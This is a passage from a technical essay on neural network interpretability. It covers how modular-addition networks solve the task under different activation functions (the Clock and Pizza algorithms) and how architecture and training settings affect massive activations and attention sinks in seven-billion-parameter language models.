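The two signs also complicate the view of an MLP as a key-value memory, which Gerstner and Schütze trace to 2021 work by Geva and colleagues. In that view, a neuron's input weights are a key that matches some pattern in the text, and its output vector is the value that the layer retrieves when the key matches. A gated neuron has two keys. The gate key mostly determines whether the neuron responds at all, and the input key determines how strongly and with which sign. Gerstner and Schütze give the example of a neuron whose gate detects that a verb should come next, while its input and output vectors both stand for the word "review". When the gate detects this, the neuron strengthens the stream's existing leaning towards or away from "review". A list of the tokens that its output vector promotes would include "review" but would not show that the neuron pushes the stream away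 from that word in half of its uses.

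## Small networks trained on modular addition with different activation functions

Algebra can show which networks could compute the same function, but not which solution training will produce. Studying this on modular addition takes little compute, because a network with a few hundred neurons can learn the task. Researchers can train the same network several times, changing only the activation function, and work out each solution from the weights.

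### The task and its solution with waves

The network receives two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$ and must output the remainder of $a+b$ after division by $p$. On a 12-hour clock, for example, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Researchers mostly use a prime $p$ such as 59 or 97, train the network on some of the $p^2$ pairs and test it on the rest. The network often memorizes its training pairs first and only much later, quite suddenly, starts to get the other pairs right, a delay known as grokking.

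In the simplest version the network has one hidden layer. Each neuron has a weight $u(a)$ for every possible first number, a weight $v(b)$ for every possible second number and an output weight $o(c)$ for every possible answer. With $\sigma$ for the activation function, the score of answer $c$ is the sum of $o(c)\,\sigma(u(a)+v(b))$ over all neurons. After training, the weights of most neurons form waves when plotted against the numbers. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down a set of such waves that solves the task:

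$$u(a)=\cos(\omega a+\varphi_a),\quad v(b)=\cos(\omega b+\varphi_b),\quad o(c)=\cos(\omega c+\varphi_{\text{out}}),\quad \omega=\frac{2\pi k}{p}.$$

The whole number $k$ is the neuron's frequency, and the three phases $\varphi$ say how far each wave is shifted. Let $A=\omega a+\varphi_a$ and $B=\omega b+\varphi_b$. If the activation function is a plain square, the neuron computes

$$(\cos A+\cos B)^2 = 1+\tfrac12\cos 2A+\tfrac12\cos 2B+\cos(A+B)+\cos(A-B).$$

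Only the term $\cos(A+B)$ depends on the sum $a+b$. Multiplying it by the output wave gives, among other terms, $\tfrac12\cos(\omega(a+b-c)+\varphi_a+\varphi_b-\varphi_{\text{out}})$. If $\varphi_{\text{out}}=\varphi_a+\varphi_b$, a condition called the phase-sum relation, the phases drop out and the neuron's contribution is largest for the correct answer. The other terms keep phases that vary from neuron to neuron, so they largely cancel when the network sums over many neurons.

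When $p=5$, $a=3$ and $b=4$, the right answer is 2. If we leave out the factor of one half, neurons of frequency 1 give a score of 1 to the answer 2, 0.31 to 1 and 3, and −0.81 to 0 and 4. Neurons of frequency 2 also give 1 to the answer 2, but −0.81 to 1 and 3, and 0.31 to 0 and 4. The two scores add up to 2 for the right answer and −0.5 for every other. A single frequency would do badly for larger $p$. With $p=59$, neurons of frequency 1 give 1 to the right answer and 0.994 to its neighbours.

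### Clock and Pizza

A transformer places each number on a circle, at angle $\omega a$, and then has to combine two points into one answer. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described two ways of doing this. The Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, adds the two angles. That requires multiplication, because

$$\cos(\omega a+\omega b)=\cos\omega a\cos\omega b-\sin\omega a\sin\omega b,$$

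and likewise for the sine. Attention can supply the products, since it multiplies values by weights that themselves depend on the input.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 3 sit at 30° and 90°, and their average lies at 60°, half the angle of the correct answer, 4. The numbers 6 and 10 also add up to 4, but their average lies at 240°, on the same line through the centre but on the opposite side. The network must give the same answer for both sides, which it can do by taking absolute values. ReLU neurons can compute these, since $|z|=\text{ReLU}(z)+\text{ReLU}(-z)$. The approximation $|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t$ then doubles the angle. It is rough with two terms, but in one network that Zhong and colleagues analysed, 44 hidden neurons together produced an almost perfect cosine.

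The two algorithms predict different scores:

$$\text{Clock: }\cos(\omega(a+b-c)),\qquad \text{Pizza: }\left|\cos\tfrac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(\omega(a+b-c)).$$

In the Pizza algorithm, the score of the right answer depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are. It is zero when they are on opposite sides of the circle, like 1 and 7 on a clock, because the midpoint between them is the centre. A network can compensate for this by using several circles, because a pair that is opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

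Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence with a quantity that is near 0 if the difference $a-b$ accounts for all the variation in the correct scores and near 1 if it accounts for none. It was 0.85 for a one-layer transformer with ordinary attention and 0.17 for the same transformer with attention fixed to be uniform. In the uniform-attention transformer, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores on a single circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. When they mixed the two kinds of attention in varying proportions, networks with mostly uniform attention learned Pizza and those with mostly ordinary attention learned Clock. Wider networks switched at a higher share of ordinary attention. Replacing ReLU with GELU gave very similar results, including the switch from Pizza to Clock. So how the network combined its inputs mattered much more than whether it used ReLU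 or GELU.

The two named algorithms describe only part of what the networks learned. By a strict criterion, just 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and the share was 6% to 12% for those with two to four layers.

Researchers also dispute whether the Clock exists in trained networks. For *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the trained models of Zhong and colleagues and examined the inputs to the MLP neurons of one frequency. In a true Clock, these inputs should form a circle, with one point for each sum. In both the supposed Clock model and the Pizza model, they found a filled disc, which is the shape produced by adding two points on a circle. They conclude that both networks use one algorithm and that the Clock, though possible, does not arise naturally. The measured scores of the two models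 still differ, so part of the disagreement is about how different two computations must be to count as two algorithms. But if the MLP receives a plain sum of waves in both models, the activation function must perform the multiplication.

### One network, five activation functions

In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) tested this directly by training a network with ReLU, GELU, SiLU, square and tanh activations, using three seeds for each and keeping everything else the same. The network had one hidden layer of 256 neurons, with $p=97$ and 30% of the pairs used for training. For every neuron with one clearly dominant frequency, Swaroop compared $\varphi_a+\varphi_b$ with $\varphi_{\text{out}}$. The last column of the table gives the share of input weights close to the neuron's highest or lowest values, which is large for a square wave and smaller for a cosine.

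| Activation | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Phase-sum correlation | Weights near the extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 100.0% | 0.999 | 0.68 |
| GELU | 99.9% | 1.000 | 0.38 |
| SiLU | 99.4% | 0.999 | 0.40 |
| Square | 99.6% | 0.940 | 0.32 |
| Tanh | 99.6% | 0.05 | 0.43 |

The correlation is lower for the square activation because almost half the neurons in those networks were dead, with input weights of practically zero. Without them, the correlation is above 0.999 as well.

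A correlation in the weights does not necessarily mean that the network relies on the pattern. To test this, Swaroop replaced the learned weights with ideal cosines, keeping only each neuron's frequency and three phases. The rebuilt networks scored 100% for ReLU, GELU, SiLU and the square, so the frequencies and phases are enough to solve the task. The account is slightly less complete for SiLU, where removing the neurons without a dominant frequency lowered accuracy from 99.4% to 95.6%.

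The weight shape did change with the activation function. Under ReLU the input weights jumped between two levels, close to a square wave, while the other activation functions gave smoother curves. The gap between ReLU and GELU in the last column is 0.30, far larger than the spread of about 0.01 between seeds. Swaroop suggests that training produces square waves because they work slightly better with ReLU. In networks built by hand with 64 neurons and random phases, square input waves reached 44% accuracy with ReLU and cosines reached 37%. With a square activation, square waves reached 80% and cosines 96%.

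I would not treat the square wave as a fingerprint of ReLU, though.

ReLU networks do not always learn square waves. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained ReLU networks with $p=23$ and 512 neurons. The weights fitted cosines almost perfectly, with only traces of the higher frequencies that would make a wave square. Their networks also used the same input weights for both numbers and trained on all pairs, so it is unclear which difference in the setup made the waves smoother.

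Of the three levels, the phenomenon and the algorithm survive a change between ReLU, GELU, SiLU and the square. The weight shape, a finer detail of how a network carries out the algorithm, does not. Location depends on chance even when the activation function stays the same. He and colleagues show that the frequencies compete within each neuron early in training and that the winner depends on the neuron's random starting weights, so a new seed changes which neurons get which frequencies.

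The shared structure also appears early in training. Swaroop applied the rebuilding procedure to networks that had just memorized their training pairs and still got almost every unseen pair wrong. With square input waves and cosine output waves, the rebuilt networks scored 85% for ReLU, 88% for GELU, 79% for SiLU and 100% for the square. The activation function can affect how long a network then takes to generalize. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports an advantage for GELU on both modular addition and modular multiplication.

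### Why the even part of the activation function matters

He et al. took a network trained with ReLU and replaced the activation function without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with $|x|$, $x^2$, $x^4$, $x^8$ and $e^x$, but fell to 4.1% with $x$ and 3.6% with $x^3$, about chance level for 23 possible answers. The two functions that failed are odd ($\sigma(-z)=-\sigma(z)$), while those that worked are even ($\sigma(-z)=\sigma(z)$) or have an even part.

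A symmetry explains the split. Shifting both $A$ and $B$ by 180° flips the sign of the neuron's input $\cos A+\cos B$ but leaves $\cos(A+B)$ unchanged, because $A+B$ moves by a full turn. An odd activation function gives opposite outputs at the two points, so its output cannot contain any $\cos(A+B)$, the one term that carries the answer.

The activation functions common in language models all have an even part:

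$$\text{ReLU}(z)=\tfrac z2+\tfrac{|z|}2,\qquad \text{GELU}(z)=\tfrac z2+z\left(\Phi(z)-\tfrac12\right),\qquad \text{SiLU}(z)=\tfrac z2+\tfrac z2\tanh\tfrac z2.$$

The three activation functions have the same odd part, $z/2$, which contributes only waves in $a$ alone and in $b$ alone, and these cancel across neurons. The functions differ only in their even parts, all of which can supply the product term, so it is not very surprising that the algorithm carries over between them.

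Tanh is odd, yet the tanh networks reached 99.6% accuracy. Their phases followed a looser rule, in which $\varphi_{\text{out}}$ equalled either $\varphi_a+\varphi_b$ or that value plus 180°. The correlation was 0.97 once Swaroop treated the two cases as the same. Networks rebuilt from ideal waves reached only 0.8% accuracy. Swaroop leaves the explanation to future work. A likely one is that the networks use their biases. Tanh is no longer odd around a nonzero bias, since $\tanh(z+0.5)$ contains a term of about $-0.36z^2$ and $\tanh(z-0.5)$ contains $+0.36z^2$. Neurons with a positive bias would then produce the product term with its sign reversed, and would need an output wave shifted by 180° to compensate. The rebuilt networks had no biases, which would explain why they failed. Comparing the sign of each neuron's bias with its phase would be an easy way to test this.

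The even part also affects the start of training. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that, in networks that start from small weights, the force that makes matching waves grow is proportional to the activation function's second derivative at zero. That derivative is about 0.8 for GELU, 0.5 for SiLU and zero for tanh, so a tanh network without biases would lack this force at the start.

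Gromov found in 2023 that the cosine weights derived for a square activation also work with other activation functions, though he showed this only numerically. GELU reached 100% accuracy only in a very wide network, and ReLU also needed more neurons than the square did. The term $z/2$ is probably part of the reason, since it adds noise that cancels only across many neurons with random phases. Trained networks can need fewer neurons than networks with random phases. Swaroop's GELU networks reached 99.9% with 256 neurons.

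### Would a gated network learn the Clock?

None of the activation functions in these experiments is gated. A gated neuron multiplies two readings of its input, which is the operation the Clock needs, and two SwiGLU neurons with opposite signs can compute a product exactly:

$$\text{SiLU}(s)\,t+\text{SiLU}(-s)\,(-t)=s\,t.$$

Adding two angles on a circle takes four products, and a pair of SwiGLU neurons can compute each one, so eight neurons per frequency could carry out the Clock's multiplication without help from attention. The same is true of GeGLU. But a gated network doesn't have to multiply this way. If a neuron's gate and input weight vectors are the same, its output contains the square of their dot product with the input, so the network can add waves first and multiply afterwards, as an ungated network does.

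The closest experiment is in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (Nema, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which compares SwiGLU, GeGLU and bilinear networks (gated networks without an activation function in the gate) with ungated networks that have the same number of parameters, all trained on addition with $p=97$. The paper reports that the gated networks recover the structure of the task and the ungated ones do not. Its measure for addition is how concentrated the scores for all input pairs are when broken down into waves. This describes only the network's output, and a clean output could come from the Clock or from many wave-adding neurons whose errors cancel. Telling these apart would require checking whether the gate in each neuron responds to one number while the input vector responds to the other. Nobody appears to have published that test, so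 whether gated networks tend towards the Clock is an open question.

The networks in these studies also lack normalization, so the results have no bearing on the choice between LayerNorm and RMSNorm. Zhong and colleagues left it out of their transformers, and the one-hidden-layer networks studied by Gromov, by Swaroop, and by He and colleagues have none.

### How far the toy results reach

Modular addition is an unusually favourable case for universality. Waves fit the task's mathematical structure exactly, and researchers can test a network on every possible input. Few language tasks have a single solution for different networks to converge on. Even in modular addition, the number of frequencies a network uses varies with its architecture. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that one-layer MLPs used every available frequency, while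 one-layer transformers used far fewer. Swaroop's comparison also has only three seeds per activation function, and its networks have a single hidden layer, so the algorithm could not appear in different layers.

Some of the structure also appears in language models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) argues that three models, including the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, represent numbers as helices and add them with a version of the Clock. Each helix combines circles with a straight line. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two helices to the last token, the MLPs of layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for $a+b$, and later MLPs convert that into the output. The main evidence for the Clock is that a helix for $a+b$ fits the model's internal state well. This shows how the model represents the sum, but not whether its MLPs compute it by adding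 angles or by a method closer to the Pizza.

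## Seven-billion-parameter models trained with one part changed

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of comparison as the modular-addition studies, but with seven-billion-parameter language models. They trained a Llama-style model from scratch, then trained it again many times with one part or setting changed. Each time, they recorded the effect on massive activations and attention sinks, two oddities found in nearly all trained transformers.

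### Massive activations and attention sinks

A massive activation is an extreme value in a few channels of the residual stream at a few tokens. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) quotes one common definition, which requires the value to exceed 100 and be at least 1,000 times the median of its layer. Sun and colleagues found that in released Llama and Qwen models, one or two early blocks write these values, which stay almost constant through the middle layers until a late block cancels them by writing the same values with the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP of layer 2 writes them and the MLP of layer 31 cancels them.

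The affected token is nearly always the first one in the text or a delimiter such as a full stop or a line break. Which token comes first hardly matters. Sun and colleagues put every token in the vocabularies of seven models in first position, and in each model more than 98% of them produced massive activations there.

An attention sink is a token, again usually the first, that receives much attention regardless of its content. A head's attention weights sum to one, so it cannot attend to nothing. But the sink's value vector is usually short, so a head that attends mostly to the sink adds little to the residual stream and is effectively switched off. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found that 77% of heads in GPT2-XL, 92% in Llama 2 7B and 99% in Llama 3 8B give the first token more than 30% of their attention on average.

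Engineers study massive activations because they interfere with storing numbers in eight bits. One extreme value stretches the range that the eight bits must cover and leaves few distinct levels for the other values. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) reviews earlier work that first attributed the amplification of such outliers to SwiGLU, and later to gated layers in general and to pre-norm. If these were the only causes, GELU models should be largely free of such outliers.

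### How a SwiGLU layer produces the extreme values

Sun and colleagues found that, at the layers that write and cancel the extreme values in Llama 2 7B, the gate values of the massive tokens are large enough for SwiGLU neurons to act as plain products of their two readings. Fold the RMSNorm gain into the weights and let $x$ be the normalized input. Channel $k$ of the MLP's output is then

$$y_k \approx \sum_i W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}\,(w_{\text{gate},i}\cdot x)(w_{\text{up},i}\cdot x) = x^\top S_k\,x,$$

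where $i$ runs over the neurons and $S_k$ is a symmetric matrix built from their weights. In most channels $S_k$ is small. In the few channels that carry massive activations it is large, and one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ dwarfs the others. Let $s$ be the matching eigenvector, scaled to length one, and $\theta$ the angle between $s$ and $x$. RMSNorm gives $x$ a length of $\sqrt d$, so $s\cdot x=\sqrt d\cos\theta$ and

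$$y_k \approx \lambda_k (s\cdot x)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\cos^2\theta.$$

Sun and colleagues print the last step as $\lambda_k\sqrt d\cos\theta$, which omits the square, but the quadratic form they derive in their appendix gives the version above. At $d=4096$, a token that points exactly along $s$ receives $4096\,\lambda_k$, not the $64\,\lambda_k$ given by the printed formula. A token pointing in a random direction has a squared cosine of about 1/4096, so it receives only about $\lambda_k$. A token at 60° from $s$ still receives a quarter of the maximum.

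However, the formula holds only for tokens pointing in one direction. The gate and input vectors of the responsible neurons lie almost along the same line, so a token pointing the opposite way would produce strongly negative gate values, and SiLU would reduce the product to nearly zero.

All the massive channels in a model share nearly the same $s$. A token that triggers one of them therefore triggers them all, and the ratios between channels, $\lambda_k/\lambda_j$, are the same for every such token.

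The first token points along $s$ because it can attend only to itself. Each head gives it a weight of one, so the attention sub-layer applies the same fixed matrix to it in every text. In the trained models, this matrix turns almost any token towards $s$. Delimiters attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so they go through nearly the same transformation.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, attribute more of this to RMSNorm. In Qwen3-4B, the massive activation arises within layer 7, where RMSNorm's learned gain before the MLP enlarges the first token more than the others, and the MLP then does most of the amplifying. The two accounts are compatible because Sun and colleagues fold the gain into the next matrices, so a large gain in Shi and colleagues' analysis appears as large weights in $S_k$.

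### From a long vector to a sink

The extreme values persist because the stream is a running sum and the middle blocks add values to these channels that are typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller. Later sub-layers receive the stream only after normalization. For example, if a stream of width 4,096 has the values 2,000 and −1,000 in two channels and values near 1 in all the others, its root mean square is about 35, so RMSNorm returns 57 and −29 in the two large channels and about 0.03 elsewhere. This removes nearly everything specific to the token. A second massive token has the same ratio between its large channels, so normalization produces almost the same vector. In Llama 2 7B, the cosine similarity between such tokens approaches 1 after layer 2.

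A head computes a massive token's key from this vector, so the key is nearly the same in every text. In heads with a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the other keys, so the first token gets the highest score by default.

This step does not require RMSNorm. LayerNorm would subtract the mean, which is around 1 in the example, and then divide by almost the same number as RMSNorm does.

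### What changed when the parts changed

The baseline has 32 layers, a width of 4,096, SwiGLU, and RMSNorm in the pre-norm position. Sun and colleagues trained it on web text. They report a budget of 100 billion tokens, but the settings in their appendix, 5,000 steps of two million tokens each, come to ten billion. In the table, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The sink ratio is the share of heads in which some position in the first half of a 64-token input receives more than 30% of the attention on average. The peak is the largest activation.

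| Part changed | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SwiGLU, pre-norm) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| GELU MLP | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| One linear layer as MLP | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Attention in place of every MLP | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| Sandwich norm | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich norm, QK variant | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gated attention, one gate per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
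| Gated attention, one gate per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |

Changing the MLP removed neither phenomenon. Models with single linear layers as MLPs, or with no MLPs, still reached peaks above 600. Sun and colleagues attribute these peaks to gradual accumulation over many layers. The peak with GELU was close to the peak with SwiGLU, so the engineers' suspicion of SwiGLU was at best partly right.

Normalization placement had a much larger effect. Sandwich norm cut the peak to about a seventh and left the sink ratio almost unchanged. Kim and colleagues had already pointed out that under pre-norm the residual connections carry large spikes from layer to layer. Sandwich norm normalizes each block's output before it is added to the residual stream. With an output gain of 1, no entry of a normalized vector of width 4,096 can exceed 64, so a peak of 520 requires larger gains or at least nine additions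 to the same channel.

DynamicTanh replaces normalization with a scaled tanh applied to each entry separately. One huge entry can then no longer shrink the rest of the vector, which is how normalization turns a long vector into a constant key. The sink ratio nevertheless rose to 61.0%. Sun and colleagues found from the attention patterns that the heads still used the first token as their sink, but did not identify the mechanism. So a model can use massive activations to form a sink, but it doesn't need them.

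The QK variant normalizes the output of each block and, on the input side, only the queries and keys, much like OLMo 2. Its peak of 92 is the lowest in the table. Sun and colleagues take this to confirm that massive activations exist mainly to influence queries and keys. A simpler explanation is that, without input normalization, a value of 3,000 would enter the MLPs and the value vectors at full size, so training would tend to suppress such values regardless of their effect on the keys.

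### Gates that make sinks unnecessary

Gated attention, which is unrelated to gated MLPs, multiplies the output of each attention head by a gate that depends on the current token's vector, so a head can switch off without a sink. With one gate per channel or per head, both the sinks and the massive activations largely disappeared, and perplexity stayed the same. A single gate shared by all heads left a sink ratio of 31.2%. Gates that did not depend on the input, or depended only on position, left ratios of 41% to 44%. To replace the sinks, a gate apparently has to depend on the text and act on each head separately.

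The idea comes from earlier work by Qiu and colleagues. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) quotes their figures for a 15-billion-parameter model, in which gating reduced the average attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and the largest activation from about 1,053 to about 94. Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in models of about one million parameters. The 7B runs agree with Qiu and colleagues' results, which suggests that the failure to reproduce them has to do with scale.

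### The same phenomenon under GELU, by another route

The quadratic amplifier cannot exist in the same form in the GELU model, where a layer's output grows at most in proportion to its input. A single layer can give channel $k$ at most about

$$y_k\approx\kappa_k\sqrt d\cos\theta,$$

where $\kappa_k$ combines the input and output weights of all neurons that read along $s$. Suppose that one layer writes the whole peak for a perfectly aligned token. The SwiGLU model then needs $\lambda_k = 3818/4096\approx0.93$, and the GELU model needs $\kappa_k = 3369/64\approx53$. A GELU layer can reach that with larger weights or with many neurons working together. Sun and colleagues report that the growth happens in a single step in this model too, but they analyse the weights only of SwiGLU models, so how the GELU layer does it remains unknown. The phenomenon survived the swap, and at least one step of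 the algorithm must have changed.

Position encoding changes another step. Gu and colleagues fed several models a single token repeated 64 times. The share of heads with a sink on the first token fell to zero in Mistral 7B and the Llama models, but only from 77% to 62% in GPT2-XL. They prove why this happens with rotary encoding. When all tokens are the same, attention averages identical values, so every position ends up with the same vector. All of these vectors become massive, and attention spreads over all positions. In GPT-2, the position vectors keep the first token distinguishable. This difference between the two kinds of model doesn't show up on ordinary text.

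Gu and colleagues also trained Llama-style models of about 60 million parameters, changing one part at a time. They tested six activation functions in the MLP, some gated and some ungated, and every model developed sinks, in 13.9% to 18.2% of heads. SwiGLU was at the top of this range, whereas in the 7B runs it had a much lower sink ratio than GELU. Sinks therefore formed with both kinds of MLP in both studies, but the results differed on which kind produced more.

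### One run per setting

Sun and colleagues mention no random seeds or repeated runs, so each row of their comparison apparently comes from one model. Without a measure of how much results vary between seeds, the best available comparison is how much the same numbers moved when only the training recipe or the head size changed.

| Setting changed | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
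| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Learning rate doubled | 10.0 | 51.5% | 3,773 |
| Learning rate divided by four | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
| AdamW's $\beta_2$ at 0.9 instead of 0.95 | 10.1 | 49.0% | 2,832 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Twice as many training tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| Head dimension 64 instead of 128 | 10.3 | 37.7% | 2,112 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |

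Removing weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every training step, more than tripled the peak, while no change to the MLP or normalization raised it. A small adjustment to $\beta_2$, which sets how long past gradients influence the optimizer, lowered the peak by about 1,000. By comparison, the gap of 449 between SwiGLU and GELU is too small to be meaningful. The gap in sink ratio, 23 percentage points, is harder to dismiss, though doubling the training data changed the ratio by 17 points.

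The drops under sandwich norm and DynamicTanh seem much safer to attribute to the changed part. None of the training settings that Sun and colleagues varied, from the learning rate to the range of positions, brought the peak below 1,400, whereas these models had peaks of 520, 92 and 153. Gated attention's sink ratios of 4.5% and 6.4% are also far from anything that changing the optimizer settings produced, but changing the positions on which the loss was computed gave a ratio of 8.0%.

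The random seed can affect results a lot in small models. When Rizwan and colleagues trained their one-million-parameter baseline with three seeds, average attention on the first token ranged from 0.089 to 0.455, a wider spread than any difference they measured between architectures. Larger models may well vary less, but nobody has measured the variation between seeds for the 7B runs.

The head-dimension result also matters when comparing released model families. GPT-2's heads have 64 dimensions and Llama's have 128, so if Llama has larger massive activations, the difference could be an effect of head size.

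### LayerNorm against RMSNorm

None of the 7B runs used LayerNorm, so the best evidence for that comparison comes from smaller models. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) trained models of about 130 million parameters on computer code with LayerNorm, RMSNorm, or RMSNorm without a learned gain. They measured kurtosis, which is 1 if all channels are equally large and reaches the number of channels if a single one dominates. Outlier channels developed with all three types of normalization, and also with post-norm. The version without learned gains had the highest kurtosis, so the gains, which earlier work had blamed, cannot be the cause.

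Removing normalization had a clear effect. He, Noci and colleagues designed a block without the usual normalization layers, scaling down each sub-layer's output and using QK-norm to keep attention stable. At 1.2 billion parameters, this model matched the pre-norm model's perplexity of 13.9, and its kurtosis never rose much above 20. Whether a model has normalization thus seems to matter more than which of the two formulas it uses, as we would expect from the algebra.

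Gu and colleagues tested post-norm in their 60-million-parameter models and found sinks in 13.5% of heads, compared with 18.2% under pre-norm. The massive activations remained, but only in the vector just before each normalization, so a researcher who recorded the residual stream after normalization would miss them.

McClendon and colleagues used LayerNorm in their main 51-million-parameter model. Their appendix describes a matched RMSNorm variant, but they report no separate results for it, so their study adds nothing to this comparison.

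### Why particular channels, and which ones

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a 200-million-parameter model in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* to find out why training favours particular channels. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the model's 1,280 channels had values above 6. They tested whether LayerNorm caused these outliers, because its mean subtraction and per-channel gains both depend on the coordinates. When they replaced it with an RMSNorm that has one gain for all channels, the model performed just as well and the outliers remained, if anything with heavier tails.

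They then tested whether rounding errors favour certain coordinates. Randomly rotating the trained model's stream barely changed its loss. Next they trained new models with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the sub-layers. These learned as well as the unrotated models, but the outliers appeared in the sub-layers' coordinates instead of the stream's. When each read from and write to the stream had its own rotation, the outliers almost disappeared. The outliers' alignment with single coordinates is therefore a side effect of training that the model does not need.

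The remaining possible cause was Adam, the optimizer used to train nearly all language models. Adam scales each weight's update according to the recent size of its gradients, so it treats coordinates individually, and rotating the model would change how it trains. Elhage and colleagues attributed the special coordinates to Adam only provisionally. A follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, instead trained a 12-million-parameter model on simple stories with plain gradient descent, and the model's residual stream had no special coordinates.

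Adam can explain why the extreme values concentrate in single channels, but not why the first token's vector is so long. Spreading a value of 2,000 evenly over 4,096 channels would put only about 31 in each and leave the vector's length unchanged. RMSNorm without a gain would still turn that vector into a nearly constant one, and a head could still use it as a sink. A model trained without Adam might therefore have the same mechanism but no massive activation by the usual definition, which is based on the values of single channels.

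Which channels carry the extreme values depends on the seed. McClendon and colleagues compared three training runs of Pythia-410m, and their three largest channels at the sink token had no overlap:

| Training run | Three largest channels |
|---|---|
| Default seed | 357, 130, 966 |
| Seed 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Seed 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

The layer where the massive activations first appeared and the position of the sink token also varied across seeds. In the default run, the three channels with the largest activations at the end of training had held that position since about step 4,000 of 143,000. These channels can partly compensate for one another. At step 16,000, ablating any one of them lowered the average attention on the first token by at most 0.015, while ablating all three lowered it by 0.08. Someone who ablated only one channel could easily conclude that it has little to do with the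 sink.

Weight decay controls the overall scale of the activations. McClendon and colleagues continued training their 51-million-parameter model from near the point where activations were largest, with and without weight decay. The median activation kept growing without weight decay, but fell by 11% with it at a constant learning rate. Across four strengths of weight decay, the highest value of the massive activation scaled roughly as $1/\sqrt{\text{weight decay}}$, so four times the decay roughly halves the peak. The 7B run without weight decay changed in the direction this predicts. These results also mean that the size of a massive activation depends on when training stops, so two released models may differ in peak size for that reason alone.

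Adam also matters here because it rescales the gradients on the weights that write to the large channels, making them strong enough to counteract weight decay. Without this rescaling, the gradients are about a hundred times too weak.

### Why size might be useful in training

Oddly, pre-norm models develop these long vectors even though every sub-layer divides out their length. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* argues that sinks and massive activations together limit how much attention mixes tokens. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) proposes that the cause of the long vectors lies in the backward pass, the part of training that computes gradients.

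If position $t$ gives the sink token $s$ an attention weight $a_{ts}$, the gradient at $t$ flows back to the sink's value vector with the same weight:

$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal L=\sum_{t\ge s}a_{ts}\,\nabla_{y_t}\mathcal L,$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the loss and $y_t$ is the head's result at $t$ before the output matrix. If 1,000 later tokens each spend half their attention on the first token and their gradients all point the same way, its value vector receives 500 times the gradient of a single position. In the models that Chen and colleagues examined, the first token's gradient at the attention input was typically 10 to 100 times the average of the next 31 tokens. On the way back to the stream, this gradient passes through RMSNorm, which shrinks it:

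$$\|\nabla_x\mathcal L\|\le\frac{\max_j|g_j|}{\text{rms}(x)}\,\|\nabla_{\text{RMSNorm}(x)}\mathcal L\|.$$

When a vector has a root mean square of 35 and the gains are 1, normalization passes back at most 1/35 of the gradient. The long vector has almost no effect on the forward pass but keeps a very large gradient from reaching the earlier layers. LayerNorm has the same factor. McClendon and colleagues tested the relation in their own model by ablating large channels one at a time. As the root mean square fell, the gradient rose in nearly exact inverse proportion, whether or not the ablated channel was the largest one.

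To test the explanation, Chen and colleagues weakened the gradient. They multiplied each value vector $v$ by $\|v\|^2/(\|v\|^2+C)$, with $C$ a learned constant for each head, which mostly affects the sink because its value vector is short. In a 0.3-billion-parameter model, the median ratio of the first token's gradient to that of other early tokens fell from about 40 to 5.6. The sinks remained, but the massive activations became much smaller. Applying the factor only in the backward pass gave a similar result. This is good evidence that gradient pressure at the sink helps to produce massive activations, at least in the Llama-like models they trained. Nobody has repeated the test with GELU or LayerNorm.

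One of the 7B runs appears to contradict the gradient account, which predicts that fewer sinks mean less pressure and smaller activations. When Sun and colleagues computed the loss only on positions 1,024 to 5,120, the sink ratio fell to 8.0%, but the peak activation rose to 42,365. However, they measured the sink ratio on 64-token inputs, and this model was never trained to predict tokens at those positions. Its heads may still attend heavily to the first token later in a text, where the training gradients come from. Measuring the sinks between positions 1,024 and 5,120 would show whether the exception is real.

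## GPT-2 with its LayerNorm removed

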